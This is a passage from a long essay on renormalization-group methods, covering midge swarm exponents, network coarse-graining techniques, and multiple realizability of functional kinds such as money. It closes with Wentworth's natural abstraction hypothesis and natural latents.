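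*Natural Swarms in 3.99 Dimensions* (Cavagna, Di Carlo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the theory's predicted exponents had a mixed record before the swarm study. The theory predicts, for instance, that the number of individuals in a region fluctuates far more than in an ordinary fluid. An experiment with vibrated discs confirmed the exponent for this effect, but one with swimming bacteria did not. Exponents measured in simulated flocks also differed from those Toner and Tu had conjectured. Cavagna and colleagues knew of no RG prediction that had been confirmed in living things.

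### Midge swarms

Midges in a swarm have no common direction of flight, but their velocities are correlated over distances much larger than the spacing between them. Cavagna and colleagues filmed wild swarms and reconstructed each midge's path. For each swarm, they measured the correlation length ξ and the time τ that velocity fluctuations take to relax. Near a critical point these should obey τ ∝ ξᶻ, where z is the dynamic exponent. In an ordinary magnet z is about 2, so doubling ξ makes fluctuations last about four times as long. In the swarms z was 1.37 ± 0.11, so doubling ξ makes them last only about 2.6 times as long.

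To explain this, Cavagna and colleagues added inertia to a version of Toner and Tu's theory. In the original, neighbours act directly on a midge's direction of flight. With inertia, they act on its rate of turning, called spin, which then rotates its velocity. The alignment forces don't depend on the swarm's overall orientation, and this symmetry means that total spin is conserved unless midges lose some to their surroundings. Conserved spin carries changes of direction through the swarm more efficiently.

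The RG then gives a value of z for each combination of ingredients, with no parameter to adjust:

| Theory or measurement, in three dimensions | z |
| --- | --- |
| Neither self-propulsion nor inertia (ordinary magnets) | 2 |
| Self-propulsion only | 1.73 |
| Inertia only (superfluid helium, some antiferromagnets) | 1.5 |
| Self-propulsion and inertia | 1.35 |
| Simulated swarms with both | 1.35 ± 0.04 |
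| Real swarms | 1.37 ± 0.11 |

Separate measurements rule out a model with inertia but no self-propulsion. The measured exponent alone cannot, because the model's prediction of 1.5 is little more than one standard error away. Midges change neighbours about as fast as their velocities relax, which shows that self-propulsion matters. Their velocity correlations fall slowly at first instead of decaying exponentially from the start, which shows inertia.

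This is why the swarm result is stronger evidence than the neural power laws. A power law fitted to neural data can have any exponent, and no theory would be refuted if the exponent were 0.8 instead of 0.9. Cavagna and colleagues' calculation gave an exponent that could have disagreed with the measured one, as those from the two theories without inertia did. The calculation also connects the exponent to the macroscopic variables velocity and spin through a symmetry and a conservation law. Ten hidden inputs can produce what looks like a power law, but they don't explain why inertia and self-propulsion should give this particular exponent.

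The agreement has weak points. The calculation treats the swarm as incompressible, and it is a first-order expansion in 4 − d, which is supposed to be small but equals 1 in three dimensions. The simulations support the result, though, because they gave 1.35 without imposing incompressibility.

The measured value also depends on the fitting method. An ordinary least-squares fit to the same swarms gives 1.16 ± 0.12. This assumes that all the error is in τ, so it underestimates the slope when ξ is also uncertain. Cavagna and colleagues therefore used a method that treats both variables alike. The switch was justified, and two other fits gave 1.32 and 1.34, but it also moved the result toward the prediction. *Dynamical renormalization group approach to the collective behaviour of swarms* (2019), however, had already argued for inertia from the shape of the correlations, when the measured z was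 still close to 1.

The loss of spin to the surroundings complicates the link with P3. This loss is a relevant operator, so in a large enough swarm it would dominate and z would rise to 1.73. It is too weak to dominate in the recorded swarms, the largest of which had 780 midges, so taking the limit of infinite size would give the wrong exponent for them. The variables that describe a swarm therefore depend on its size as well as its symmetries.

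Cavagna and colleagues chose velocity and spin from their knowledge of physics, not with an algorithm, so the swarm study supports the idea that symmetries fix macro-variables but does not test P1 or P2. It also doesn't show that midges respond to the variables in the theory. Each midge interacts only with others nearby, and the swarm can have a predictable large-scale velocity field without any midge tracking it.

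## Networks without spatial distance

Midges in a swarm have positions, so it is clear which are near each other. Many networks, such as friendships, chemical reactions in a cell or links between web pages, have nodes and links but no positions. The renormalization group merges things that are near each other, so researchers must first define nearness, as Meshulam and colleagues did for neurons by using correlation.

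The number of links on the shortest path between two nodes could serve as a distance, but in most real networks these paths are very short. Song, Havlin and Makse (2005), in *Self-similarity of complex networks*, studied a sample of 325,729 web pages. Each extra step multiplied the number of pages within reach by about 3.6, so roughly ten steps are enough to reach them all. Gabrielli, Garlaschelli and colleagues (2024), in *Network Renormalization*, review the many ways around this problem. They note that most of the simpler methods would be equivalent on a regular lattice but can give contradictory results on a real network.

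A network of six nodes is enough to show how the methods differ. Nodes A, B and C form one triangle, D, E and F form another, and a single link joins C to D. Intuitively, each triangle should become one coarse node.

### Boxes

Song and colleagues cover a network with as few boxes as possible, where any two nodes in a box must be fewer than ℓ steps apart. Each box becomes a coarse node, and two coarse nodes are linked if any member of one was linked to a member of the other. With ℓ = 2, members of a box must be direct neighbours, so the only way to cover the six nodes with two boxes is to make each triangle a box. With ℓ = 3 there are four ways, because C and D can each go in either box. One of them makes a box of A, B and D, although D has no direct link to A or B. *From Spatial to Spectral* (2025) criticizes box covering for producing such groups.

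The statistics of the coarse network depend less on the choice of boxes. The number of boxes falls as a power of ℓ, with an exponent d_B of 4.1 for the web pages and 6.3 for a network of film actors. In both networks, the share of nodes with k links also falls as a power, k^(−γ). Merging the web pages leaves γ unchanged, and Song and colleagues derive the relation

γ = 1 + d_B/d_k,

where d_k describes how a coarse node's number of links compares with that of the best-connected node inside it. For the web, d_k is 2.5, so the formula gives 2.64, against a directly measured 2.6. *Complex networks renormalization* (2008) compares two covering algorithms and finds that its main results hardly depend on which one is used. This resembles the situation in magnets, where different block rules give different block spins but the same exponents.

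But some networks, such as the Internet's physical network, do not keep their statistics under this procedure. Gabrielli and colleagues add that even when the distribution of links stays the same, the clustering (how often two neighbours of a node are linked to each other) does not follow the same scaling. Researchers still define boxes in different ways. *Self-similarity of mobility networks* (2026) fixes the number of nodes in a box instead of its width.

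### Hidden coordinates

In 2018 Guillermo García-Pérez, Marián Boguñá and Ángeles Serrano proposed a method that assumes the nodes do have positions, which one can infer from the links. Gabrielli and colleagues describe the underlying model. Each node has a popularity κ and a place on a circle, where nearby nodes are similar to each other. Two nodes a distance d apart on the circle share a link with probability

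1 / [1 + (d/μκκ′)^β],

where μ sets the average number of links and β, which is above 1 here, controls the clustering. With β = 2, the probability is 1/2 when d equals μκκ′ and 1/5 at twice that distance. Popular nodes can therefore have links right across the circle, which explains why paths are short. Popularity and place together give each node a position in a hyperbolic plane, a curved surface on which the available room grows exponentially with distance.

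For a real network, a program searches for the coordinates that make the observed links most likely. The method then merges consecutive nodes around the circle into groups of equal size. Within each group, it adds up the nodes' values of κ^β and averages their positions on the circle, and the formula for links keeps approximately the same form. This procedure, applied to the finest of five maps of the human brain's connections, reproduced the properties of the four coarser maps well.

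The analyst still chooses the size of the groups. If they are pairs, as is common, the six-node network becomes three coarse nodes, at least one of which must combine nodes from both triangles. Villegas, Gili and colleagues (2022) object in *Laplacian Renormalization Group for heterogeneous networks* that the method assumes the hidden space in advance. They also note that the average number of links per node changes from step to step, which forces researchers to prune links.

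### Diffusion

Villegas and colleagues instead define nearness by diffusion. Suppose a unit of heat starts at node i and spreads along the links. The graph Laplacian L governs how it spreads. This matrix has each node's number of links on the diagonal, −1 for each pair of linked nodes, and 0 elsewhere. Entry (i, j) of exp(−τL) is the amount of heat at node j after time τ. An eigenvector of L with eigenvalue λ is a pattern of heat that keeps its shape while its amplitude is multiplied by exp(−λτ).

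The eigenvalues for the six-node network are 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Evenly spread heat has eigenvalue 0 and never fades. In the pattern with eigenvalue 0.44, one triangle is warm and the other cold. This difference fades slowly because heat can cross only through the link between C and D. At τ = 1, the difference has 65% of its original size, while the three patterns with eigenvalue 3 have 5% and the pattern with eigenvalue 4.56 has 1%.

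Villegas and colleagues give two rules for turning this into coarse nodes. The more rigorous rule keeps the patterns whose eigenvalues are below 1/τ, then merges nodes, starting with the pairs that exchange the most heat, until there are as many coarse nodes as patterns kept. At τ = 1 it keeps two patterns, and the pairs that exchange the most heat lie inside the triangles, so each triangle becomes a coarse node.

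The simpler rule joins two nodes if the heat that passes between them is at least as large as the heat that one of them retains when it starts there. At τ = 1, C retains 0.232 of its own heat and receives 0.235 of A's, so A and C join, and so do B and C. Only 0.135 passes between C and D, so the triangles stay separate. The two rules agree at τ = 1 but not at every time:

| Diffusion time τ | Coarse nodes, eigenvalue rule | Coarse nodes, simpler rule |
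| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |

If applied exactly, the simpler rule does not merge the triangles at any finite time, because C always keeps slightly more of its own heat than it passes to D. In practice, programs relax the threshold for numerical stability, and with a typical tolerance of 0.001 the triangles merge at about τ = 11.

The network's structure can guide the choice of τ. Villegas and colleagues calculate an entropy from the relative sizes of the patterns and look for the times at which it falls fastest. A network of dense blocks with weak links between them has one such time for the blocks and another for the connections between blocks. In some networks the entropy falls at a constant rate, so there is no preferred time. Villegas and colleagues concede that, as in ordinary real-space RG, "there is no unique way to generate new groups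 of supernodes".

### Interactions among more than two nodes

A list of links can also leave out part of the structure. For example, it shows the same three links whether three people wrote one paper together or each pair of them wrote a separate one. *Simplex path integral and simplex renormalization group for high-order interactions* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends the Laplacian method to such cases. One can merge nodes according to how influence spreads through groups of three or more, and then examine how this changes the pairwise links. For pairwise interactions in a connected network, the extended method gives the same results as the original.

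If influence in the six-node network spreads only through groups of three, nothing passes between the triangles, because the link between C and D belongs to no such group. The slow pattern then never fades. Higher-order interactions are usually sparse, so Cheng and colleagues had to design their method to handle disconnected pieces like these. Gabrielli and colleagues report that most higher-order networks look scale-invariant only for particular group sizes, so the scaling one finds depends on which interactions one follows.

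### A model that accepts any grouping

Elena Garuccio, Margherita Lalli and Diego Garlaschelli took the opposite approach and did not choose a grouping at all. They looked for a random-graph model that keeps its form however one merges the nodes. In the simplest version, each node has a positive "fitness" x, and two nodes share a link with probability

p = 1 − exp(−δxx′),

independently of all other links, where δ sets the overall density. Two groups have no link between them only if every pair of members lacks one. The probability of that is the product of all the factors exp(−δxx′), which equals exp(−δXX′), where X and X′ are the total fitnesses of the groups. The groups therefore follow the same formula as the nodes, with the same δ.

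For example, suppose δ = 0.1, one country contains two firms with fitness 1 and 2, and another contains a single firm with fitness 3. The two possible links have probabilities 0.26 and 0.45, so the chance of at least one is 0.59. Applying the formula directly to the two countries, each with fitness 3, gives the same probability. If links are independent and one link between members is enough to connect two groups, this is the only non-trivial form with this property, apart from optional factors for properties such as distance.

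The model works well for international trade when it uses gross domestic product as fitness and includes a factor for geographic distance. Researchers fitted δ at one level and could then predict the network's main properties as they merged 183 countries into 100 and then 50 units. But the model allows Norway to be merged with Peru just as it allows Norway to be merged with Sweden, so a consistent large-scale description does not require a natural set of coarse nodes.

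### Comparisons on the same network

Guadagnuolo, Nurisso and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonic morphisms and dynamical invariants in network renormalization*, compare three methods on a European road network. They test whether each node has equally many neighbours in each of the groups that border its own. They prove that if every node does, a walker who follows a randomly chosen link at each step is equally likely to enter each bordering group when leaving a group, wherever in the group the walk began. A random walk on the coarse network then reproduces the sequence of groups that the original walker visits, but not the time spent in each.

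The table gives the share of nodes that pass, averaged over groups, with the percentage of nodes eliminated in brackets. The third method trains a neural network to preserve the overall distribution of the Laplacian's eigenvalues:

| Method | Light compression | Stronger compression | Strongest compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden coordinates | 0.20 (50%) | 0.20 (75%) | above 0.80 (99%) |
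| Diffusion | 0.83 (33%) | 0.73 (84%) | 0.77 (90% or more) |
| Neural network | 0.5 | falling | near 0 |

Averages over 16 networks show the same three patterns. In a few networks, including one of Facebook friendships, the diffusion method passed the test exactly at some scales, although nobody designed it to.

The methods do not converge on one set of coarse nodes. The test also favours diffusion, since a random walk is a form of diffusion. Some of the recovery at strong compression is automatic, because a node whose neighbours all belong to its own group always passes, and large groups contain many such nodes.

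*Edge-Response Renormalization Group for Multiscale Physical Networks* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of process explicit. Its method scores each link by applying a disturbance across it, such as a current that enters at one end and leaves at the other, and tends to merge the ends of links with low scores. A simple version of the score is the link's conductance times the resistance between its ends. In the six-node network with unit conductances, the sides of the triangles score 2/3 and the link between C and D scores 1, so the electrical response favours merging the triangles.

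If the links are instead springs on free hinges, lying flat on a table, all seven score 1, because removing any of them would let the frame move in a new way. There is then no reason to merge anything, even though the nodes and their connections are the same. A similar contrast appears in a larger irregular network studied by You and colleagues, where only a few links are indispensable for current but many are for forces.

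Their main score also accounts for how slowly the response fades. With it, they reduced simulated conducting networks to about 16% of their nodes before the error in the response reached 10%. Simulated mechanical networks reached that error at about 44% of their nodes, and merging had made some of them floppy. They also tested several methods on 90 networks extracted from microscope images of silver nanowires. Their own method compressed these networks the most for an error of about 10%, while the diffusion method did well only as long as it kept at least about 70% of the nodes. This comparison is biased the other way, because the error measures the response that their method is meant to preserve.

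### Learned variables on irregular graphs

These methods choose which nodes to merge, whereas RSMI learns a variable for a block chosen in advance. *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems* defines the block's distant environment by the number of links on the shortest path to it, and applies RSMI to a dimer model on an Ammann–Beenker tiling. This quasicrystal of squares and rhombuses never repeats exactly, but it contains enlarged copies of its own pattern. As in the square-lattice model, every vertex touches exactly one dimer. Physicists had conjectured that the dimers, like the tiles, look the same at certain larger scales.

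The natural blocks surround the vertices of an enlarged copy of the tiling, where each vertex has three, four, five or eight links. The program added bits to H until the information stopped rising. Blocks around eight-link vertices needed four bits, and those around three-link vertices needed two. At eight-link vertices, the program used only eight of the 16 possible four-bit codes, all equally often. Rotating a block around an eight-link vertex by 45 degrees moves each code to the next in a closed cycle, so the variable behaves like a clock hand with eight positions, one for each link. Likewise, the variable at a three-link vertex has three positions.

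Three bits are enough to label eight states, but the program's three-bit codes retained less information. Each of the four bits it learned splits the eight directions into two opposite halves, and three such splits can distinguish only six directions. The code length therefore depends on the type of code as well as the number of states.

The clock hands act as larger dimers. When the hand at one vertex points along a link, the hand at the other end nearly always points back, and each vertex pairs with exactly one neighbour. The frequencies also fit this pairing, since an eight-position hand points in each direction one time in eight, and a three-position hand points toward its neighbour with eight links equally often. The pattern recurred when lengths grew by factors of about 5.8 and 34, with blocks of up to 2,760 links at the larger factor. It did not appear at the intermediate scales tested,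 although the tiling repeats there.

The physicists chose the blocks from the known structure of the tiling, but blocks defined only by path length gave the same clock variables. In *Coarse graining systems on inhomogeneous graphs using contrastive learning*, Gökmen, Biswas and colleagues point out that correlations between the learned variables also show which coarse nodes should be linked. The data therefore determine both the variables and the coarse network, given the original graph and its distances.

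The other test used antiferromagnets on random graphs built so that the nodes fall into two sets, with nearly all links running between them. One bit per block was enough, and the learned weights had opposite signs on the two sets. Combining the blocks gave an order parameter for the whole graph, even when up to 7.5% of the faces had crossed links that spoiled the division. With crossed links in 5% of the faces, the learned division cut about 95% as many links as the best known division. A simple local search did better on these graphs but took longer.

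Both tests used graphs with clear local structure, where counting links is a good substitute for spatial distance. In the quasicrystal, the environment began 9 steps from the centre of the block at the smaller scale and 40 steps at the larger. On the sample of web pages, a radius of 40 steps would leave no environment. These results therefore do not show that RSMI would work on a small-world network.

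### Who fixes the coarse nodes

On real networks, the coarse nodes depend on what the analyst chooses to count as near. C1 is therefore weaker here than for magnets, where distance is part of the system. It still holds in the question-relative sense. If the question is how heat or current spreads, the links determine the rates, and a large gap between eigenvalues, like the one between 0.44 and 3, makes the grouping fairly insensitive to the remaining settings. Without such a gap, the choice of scale matters much more.

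Sometimes a real process determines which nodes count as near each other. An engineer simplifying a model of a conducting film has good reason to use the film's electrical response, while one predicting whether it will tear has good reason to use its mechanical response. Neither needs to claim that the film has only one correct set of coarse nodes.

What counts as a node in the original network may also be somebody's choice. Gabrielli and colleagues note that agencies often collect data on epidemics and economic shocks for whole populations or industries, while infections spread between people and shocks between firms. Models built directly on such aggregates failed to capture what happened at the finer level in the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic.

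## Functional kinds and physical macro-variables

Biology and economics are full of functional kinds, which are categories defined by what their members do, whatever their physical form. Banks and firms, for example, become nodes in an economic network because of what they do. A human heart has four chambers of muscle, an insect's heart is a tube along its back, and a surgeon can replace a failing heart with a pump of plastic and metal. A contract can be ink on paper, a handshake or a click on a web page. According to P4, the variables people's values concern are macro-variables of the same sort as magnetization. Many of those variables involve functional kinds, so P4 depends partly on how much money or a heart has in common with a magnet.

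### Multiple realizability

Philosophers call a kind multiply realizable if very different physical structures can produce it. In 1967 Hilary Putnam used this feature of functional kinds to argue against some philosophers' view that pain is identical to a particular brain state. If it were, he argued, every creature in pain would have to be in that state, including octopuses, whose nervous systems are very different from ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* adds suitably programmed computers and extraterrestrials made of green slime as other possible candidates for feeling pain.

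Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science other than basic physics. The main example is Gresham's law, often summarized as "bad money drives out good". When the United States stopped putting silver in its dimes and quarters in 1965, for instance, people spent the new coins and kept the old ones, and within a few years silver coins had nearly vanished from circulation. Fodor points out that people have paid with strings of wampum (shell beads), with dollar bills and by signing cheques. A physical description of all these payments would be a long list joined by "or". An "immortal econophysicist" could complete the list at the end of time, but the list still wouldn't cover payments people could have made and didn't. If economists instead treated every material as a separate kind of money, they would have no general laws about money.

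Fodor concludes that there are special sciences "because of the way the world is put together", and not because markets are too complicated for physicists. This resembles C1, since it holds that the world determines the categories of economics. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, objects that Fodor wavers between two versions of the claim. On the modest version, economists can work without studying physics. On the ambitious one, the economic facts could have differed even if all the physical facts had been the same, which Loewer finds immensely implausible. C1 conflicts with the ambitious version, because a system cannot fix its macro-variables if they can vary independently of it.

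### Universality as an explanation

Fodor did not explain how such different things can obey the same law. In *Autonomy of Theories*, Batterman (2017) asks how systems that differ radically at small scales can behave almost identically at large ones, and treats this as a problem for science as well as philosophy. The RG explains this for critical points. Butterfield (2014), in *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization*, agrees that universality, as in the critical exponents that fluids share with magnets, is a form of multiple realizability. He also reports Batterman's more ambitious suggestion that the RG could help explain the independence of properties as far from physics as pain. If the same explanation worked for money, it would strongly support P4.

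The explanation has several premises, and none of them holds for money. One premise is that a single space of models contains all the systems in question. Physicists can describe a fluid and a magnet by energy functions with different couplings, but no known energy function describes both a coin and a bank record with only the couplings changed.

The systems must also flow to the same fixed point. Coarse-graining a silver coin yields its density, stiffness and conductivity, which are much the same as those of a silver spoon. Coarse-graining a banknote yields the properties of paper. A bank balance is a pattern of charge in a computer's memory, and the physics of that memory is the same if it holds photographs instead. Classifying things by their large-scale physics therefore groups each form of money with things that are not money.

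A system's dimension, symmetry and range of interactions determine its universality class. No combination of these properties is shared by coins, notes and bank records but not by spoons and photographs.

How much this matters depends on how the RG explains universality. Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, argues that RG explanations work by finding properties that microscopically different systems share. On this view, the explanation fails for money because the common properties are missing. Batterman denies that RG explanations work this way, and in *Universality and RG Explanations* (2017) emphasizes instead that universal behaviour is stable when the details change. Money has some of this stability, since a shop can switch from coins to cards and keep trading. But Batterman adds that the stability itself needs an explanation,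 and the RG can give one only where there is an RG flow.

A defender could start from traders and goods instead of atoms and look for a flow at that level. That might explain some large-scale regularities in trade, but it could not explain why it doesn't matter what money is made of, because a description in terms of traders and goods already leaves the material out.

Multiple realizability does not entail universality. Woodward (2023), in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, imagines humans with carbon brains and Martians with silicon brains who both obey the laws of everyday psychology, but only when their brains are in one very special condition. With any small change in wiring or chemistry, the laws would fail. Psychology would then be multiply realizable but neither universal nor independent of brain science. So even a complete theory of universality would not cover every functional kind.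 Lyre likewise argues that multiple realizability comes in many varieties, which need different treatments.

For hearts, natural selection is a better explanation. Alexander Rosenberg attributes multiple realization throughout the special sciences to it. Selection favours structures for their effects, so any structure that moves blood well enough can spread. For money, economists have models, such as the one Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright published in 1989, in which traders come to accept a common medium of exchange because each expects the others to accept it. Unlike the microscopic differences in a magnet, those among hearts and among forms of money do not shrink as the scale increases, but selection keeps the effect the same for hearts and traders' expectations keep it the same for money.

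### Malfunction, belief and scale

A heart that has stopped pumping is still a heart. Ruth Millikan explains this by the heart's history. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce, and this heart exists as a result. It therefore has the function of pumping even when it cannot pump. Magnetization has no such function, so iron that loses its spontaneous magnetization above 1,043 kelvin is not failing to do anything.

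Millikan's account also implies that an atom-for-atom copy of a heart, assembled by chance, would have no function. If so, the present state of the atoms does not determine whether something is a heart, and being a heart is not a macro-variable of that state. It might be a macro-variable of a much longer history that includes the heart's ancestors. Robert Cummins's rival account avoids this result by defining a part's function as what it contributes to a larger system now, but this makes it hard to explain why a stopped heart still has the function of pumping.

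Money depends on belief as well as history. John Searle argued that a piece of paper is money partly because people collectively accept it as money. At midnight on 8 November 2016, the Indian government withdrew the legal-tender status of all 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, about 86% of the country's cash by value. The paper had not changed, but shops could refuse the notes the next morning.

Money is still not a matter of opinion, because anyone can be wrong about whether a particular note is legal tender. People's beliefs are also facts about the world, so a system that includes those people can determine what counts as money. But what counts as money depends on how people classify things, because their classifications are part of that system.

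Those classifications can also change what they describe, which Ian Hacking called a looping effect. One of Hacking's examples is multiple personality. In the early 1970s, patients with this diagnosis typically had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was 17, as patients and doctors learned what to expect. A network trained on data from before the change might have learned a different variable from one trained afterwards. Iron atoms do not react to theories of magnetism. (Many social kinds are less sensitive to belief than money is. An economy can be in recession even if nobody in it has the concept.)

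Money also has no typical size. A bank record sits in memory cells less than a micron across, a coin is about two centimetres wide, and the largest stone discs used as money on the island of Yap measure more than three metres. Energy doesn't give money a scale either, since storing a balance of a billion dollars takes about as much energy as storing a balance of one dollar. A magnet at its critical point has no typical length, but its patterns at different lengths are statistically alike, and a power law relates them. No rescaling turns a memory cell into a stone disc, so money has no obvious place in the RG's ranking of quantities by how they change with scale.

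### Roles in physics

Knox and Wallace (2023), in *Functionalism Fit for Physics*, argue that physics defines some of its macro-variables by what they do, just as functional kinds are defined by their roles. On their view, a liquid is anything that obeys the Navier–Stokes equation for incompressible flow, which relates a fluid's velocity to its pressure, density and viscosity. Water, molasses and molten brass all qualify. A liquid's viscosity is the number that makes the equation reproduce its flow.

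Knox and Wallace call this constitutive functionalism. They contrast it with causal-role functionalism, which defines a quantity by its role and then looks for something in the microscopic theory that fills it. No microscopic quantity is an obvious candidate for viscosity. To derive the equation, physicists decompose the jagged density of the molecules into waves and look for conditions under which the long waves evolve almost independently of the short ones. Further approximations give the equation, and physicists read the viscosity off it. Someone who insisted on a microscopic counterpart for each term would have to call water a "zombie liquid", which behaves like a liquid without being one.

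This answers one objection to P4, because definition by role does not distinguish money from viscosity. Functional kinds and physical macro-variables still differ over malfunction. Knox and Wallace say that oobleck, a mixture of starch and water, is a liquid when it drips from a spoon and a solid when it resists being hit by the same spoon. By that rule, a heart would stop being a heart whenever it stopped beating, yet a stopped heart is a malfunctioning heart. There is also a derivation showing why so many collections of molecules fill the role of a liquid, and money has no such derivation.

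### Doubts about multiple realization

Some philosophers think that Fodor exaggerated how different the members of a functional kind are, or how useful such a kind can be. Jaegwon Kim compared pain to jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Tests on jadeite alone are no evidence about nephrite, so jade is a poor subject for scientific laws. If the physical states underlying pain in different species had nothing in common, studies of human pain would likewise be no evidence about pain in octopuses.

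The same worry arises for money, where one can ask why anything learned from silver coins should apply to bank deposits. Presumably it does because people use both to pay for things and expect others to accept them. This common feature depends on the users, so a description of only the coins and the banks' computers would leave it out.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro reject Fodor's premise, arguing in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* that the evidence for multiple realization is much weaker than philosophers have assumed. They discuss experiments in which scientists rewired young ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex. The ferrets could see using this part of the brain, but their vision was worse than normal on some fine discriminations. Polger and Shapiro think this suggests that the rewired cortex and a normal visual cortex do not realize quite the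 same ability. The rewired cortex had also developed columns like those of a normal visual cortex, which they think suggests that the two are not so different.

Woodward objects that this counts both similarities and differences against multiple realization. Whether two structures are equivalent depends on which effects one wants to explain. Water and oil, for example, obey the same equation of flow despite their different viscosities. Similarly, silver and copper-nickel American quarters had the same purchasing power in 1966, but people hoarded only the silver ones.

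If Polger and Shapiro are right, their argument weakens Fodor's position more than it weakens P4. The columns in the ferrets' brains are the sort of shared structure that Reutlinger thinks an RG explanation needs. A functional kind whose members share such structure is more like a physical macro-variable than one whose members share only a role.

### Autonomy by degrees

The best case for P4 relies on a weaker resemblance. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, develops Woodward's idea that a large-scale fact can make smaller details unnecessary without making them irrelevant from the start. Let b be a microscopic fact, B the macroscopic fact that it produces, and A another macroscopic fact to be predicted. Then A is autonomous from b, given B, if

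P(A|b) > P(A), but P(A|B and b) ≈ P(A|B).

Suppose a shop completes 99% of the sales in which a customer offers the full price, whether in cash or by card. A payment must take some physical form, but once we know that the customer has offered the full price, knowing whether it was in cash or by card doesn't help us predict whether the sale will go through. If the card reader is faulty and only 95% of card sales succeed, this is only approximately true. It becomes exact again if we add the condition that the reader works.

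Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees, and it belongs to particular facts rather than whole sciences. Robertson notes that evolutionary biology can explain without quantum mechanics why European robins migrate, but explaining how they navigate requires it. Autonomy is also compatible with reduction. Even if physicists could derive the large-scale regularity from the small-scale one, the small-scale details would still add nothing once B was known.

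An ideal coarse-graining satisfies a closely related condition, with H corresponding to B and the environment to A. If H retains all the information that a block shares with its environment, then once H is known, the block's details give no further information about the environment. Money and magnetization can therefore be, in a broad sense, the same sort of macro-variable, because each can replace many details in predicting something else.

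That makes P4 defensible, but it weakens the inference to C2. In RSMI, the target of prediction is always the distant environment, and the theorem of Gordon and colleagues depends on this, whereas an economist chooses A case by case. Woodward also acknowledges that conditional irrelevance, unlike the RG for certain problems, provides no method for finding the right variables.

### Would distant information reveal money?

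One could try to close this gap by running an RSMI program on economic data. The block could be one country, the buffer its neighbours and the environment the rest of the world. Traders buy oil where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, so its price moves in much the same way everywhere. If rises and falls are equally common, and the price moves in the same direction in the block and the environment in 95% of months, then the two share 0.71 bits of information. The program would therefore find a variable, perhaps an index of commodity prices or interest rates.

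The variable would be a quantity measured in money, not the category "money". If every country in every sample uses money, then using money has zero entropy and can have no mutual information with any other variable. The data also presuppose the category, because somebody had to recognize a price as an amount of money. Cluster labels would have presupposed connectivity in percolation in much the same way.

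Including societies without money would provide some variation, but mutual information measures statistical dependence, whereas a functional kind groups things by what they do. The wampum of seventeenth-century New England and a modern payment app are both money, although fluctuations in their use are statistically independent. Conversely, oil prices and airline share prices can be strongly dependent without being the same kind of thing.

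Universality also requires more than mutual information. A magnet in one laboratory shares no information with a fluid in another, and physicists assign them to the same class by comparing their measured exponents. A researcher could likewise train a program on many economies separately. In a country with high inflation, the program would probably find the general price level, which determines how much the currency can buy. But to show that the variables from different economies were all forms of the same thing, the researcher would need a counterpart to the scaling dimension. No such number is known for money, so the researcher has to rely on already knowing what money does to recognize it in the results.

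## The variables that values concern

People value their friends, kept promises and freedom from suffering, and none of these appears in a list of particles. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth gives homelier examples: people care about pants, windows and trees, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI system to act on human values. The system learns its own model of the world, and an instruction to protect trees is useful only if something in that model corresponds to trees. If P4 and C2 are true, the world fixes these variables, so a system that models the world well has a good chance of finding them. (It might still not care about them, which is a separate problem.)

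### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same abstractions, and that humans mostly use these too. Wentworth also proposes that these abstractions are mostly the information about one part of the world that reaches distant parts.

One argument for the hypothesis is that children learn words from very few examples. There are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures made of a million black or white pixels, and a rule for "apple" could classify each of them either way. A learner with no prior expectations would need a label for every picture, but a small child needs to see only one or two apples. The child must therefore start with a short list of things that a word might mean. Wentworth thinks this list comes from the world. It could also come from similarities between human brains, so the argument is better evidence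 about humans than about minds in general.

The mathematical part of the hypothesis starts from a region surrounded by nested shells, where influence can travel outward only from one shell to the next. Each shell contains no more information about the region than the shell inside it. The amount can't fall below zero, so it eventually levels off. According to Wentworth's telephone theorem, named after the children's game, only information that passes almost perfectly from shell to shell survives over long distances. The argument doesn't involve an observer, and Wentworth describes abstraction as "mostly about the structure of the world".

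But the strict limit excludes too much. In a cold Ising magnet, only the direction of the magnetization, one bit, survives at any distance. At the critical point, the information that a fixed block shares with its surroundings falls to zero as the buffer between them widens, so nothing survives, not even the magnetization, which is the most relevant operator there. Keeping the magnetization requires choosing a finite distance.

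The abstraction also depends on how the shells are drawn. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagines a house with an antenna that beams an episode of *The Simpsons* in one direction. Wentworth agrees that shells drawn along the beam would give a different abstraction from shells drawn another way. In versions of the theory without shells, the episode is an abstraction that belongs to the beam, much as a gear's speed of rotation belongs to the gear.

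### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure of translating its concepts into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ and X₂ tell us nothing more about each other.
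- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂.

For two well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium, the temperature is approximately a natural latent. It can be determined from either portion alone, and the detailed states of the two portions share no other information.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations, divide the observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and have latents that satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural.

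The proof starts from the fact that whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's latent. If Alice can read her latent from either of them alone, it is part of what they have in common, so Bob's latent determines it. For the converse, X₁ alone always satisfies mediation, because once we know X₁ there is nothing left to learn about it. The same is true of X₂. Bob could therefore use either one as his latent, and Alice's guarantee has to cover both cases, so each of them must determine her latent.

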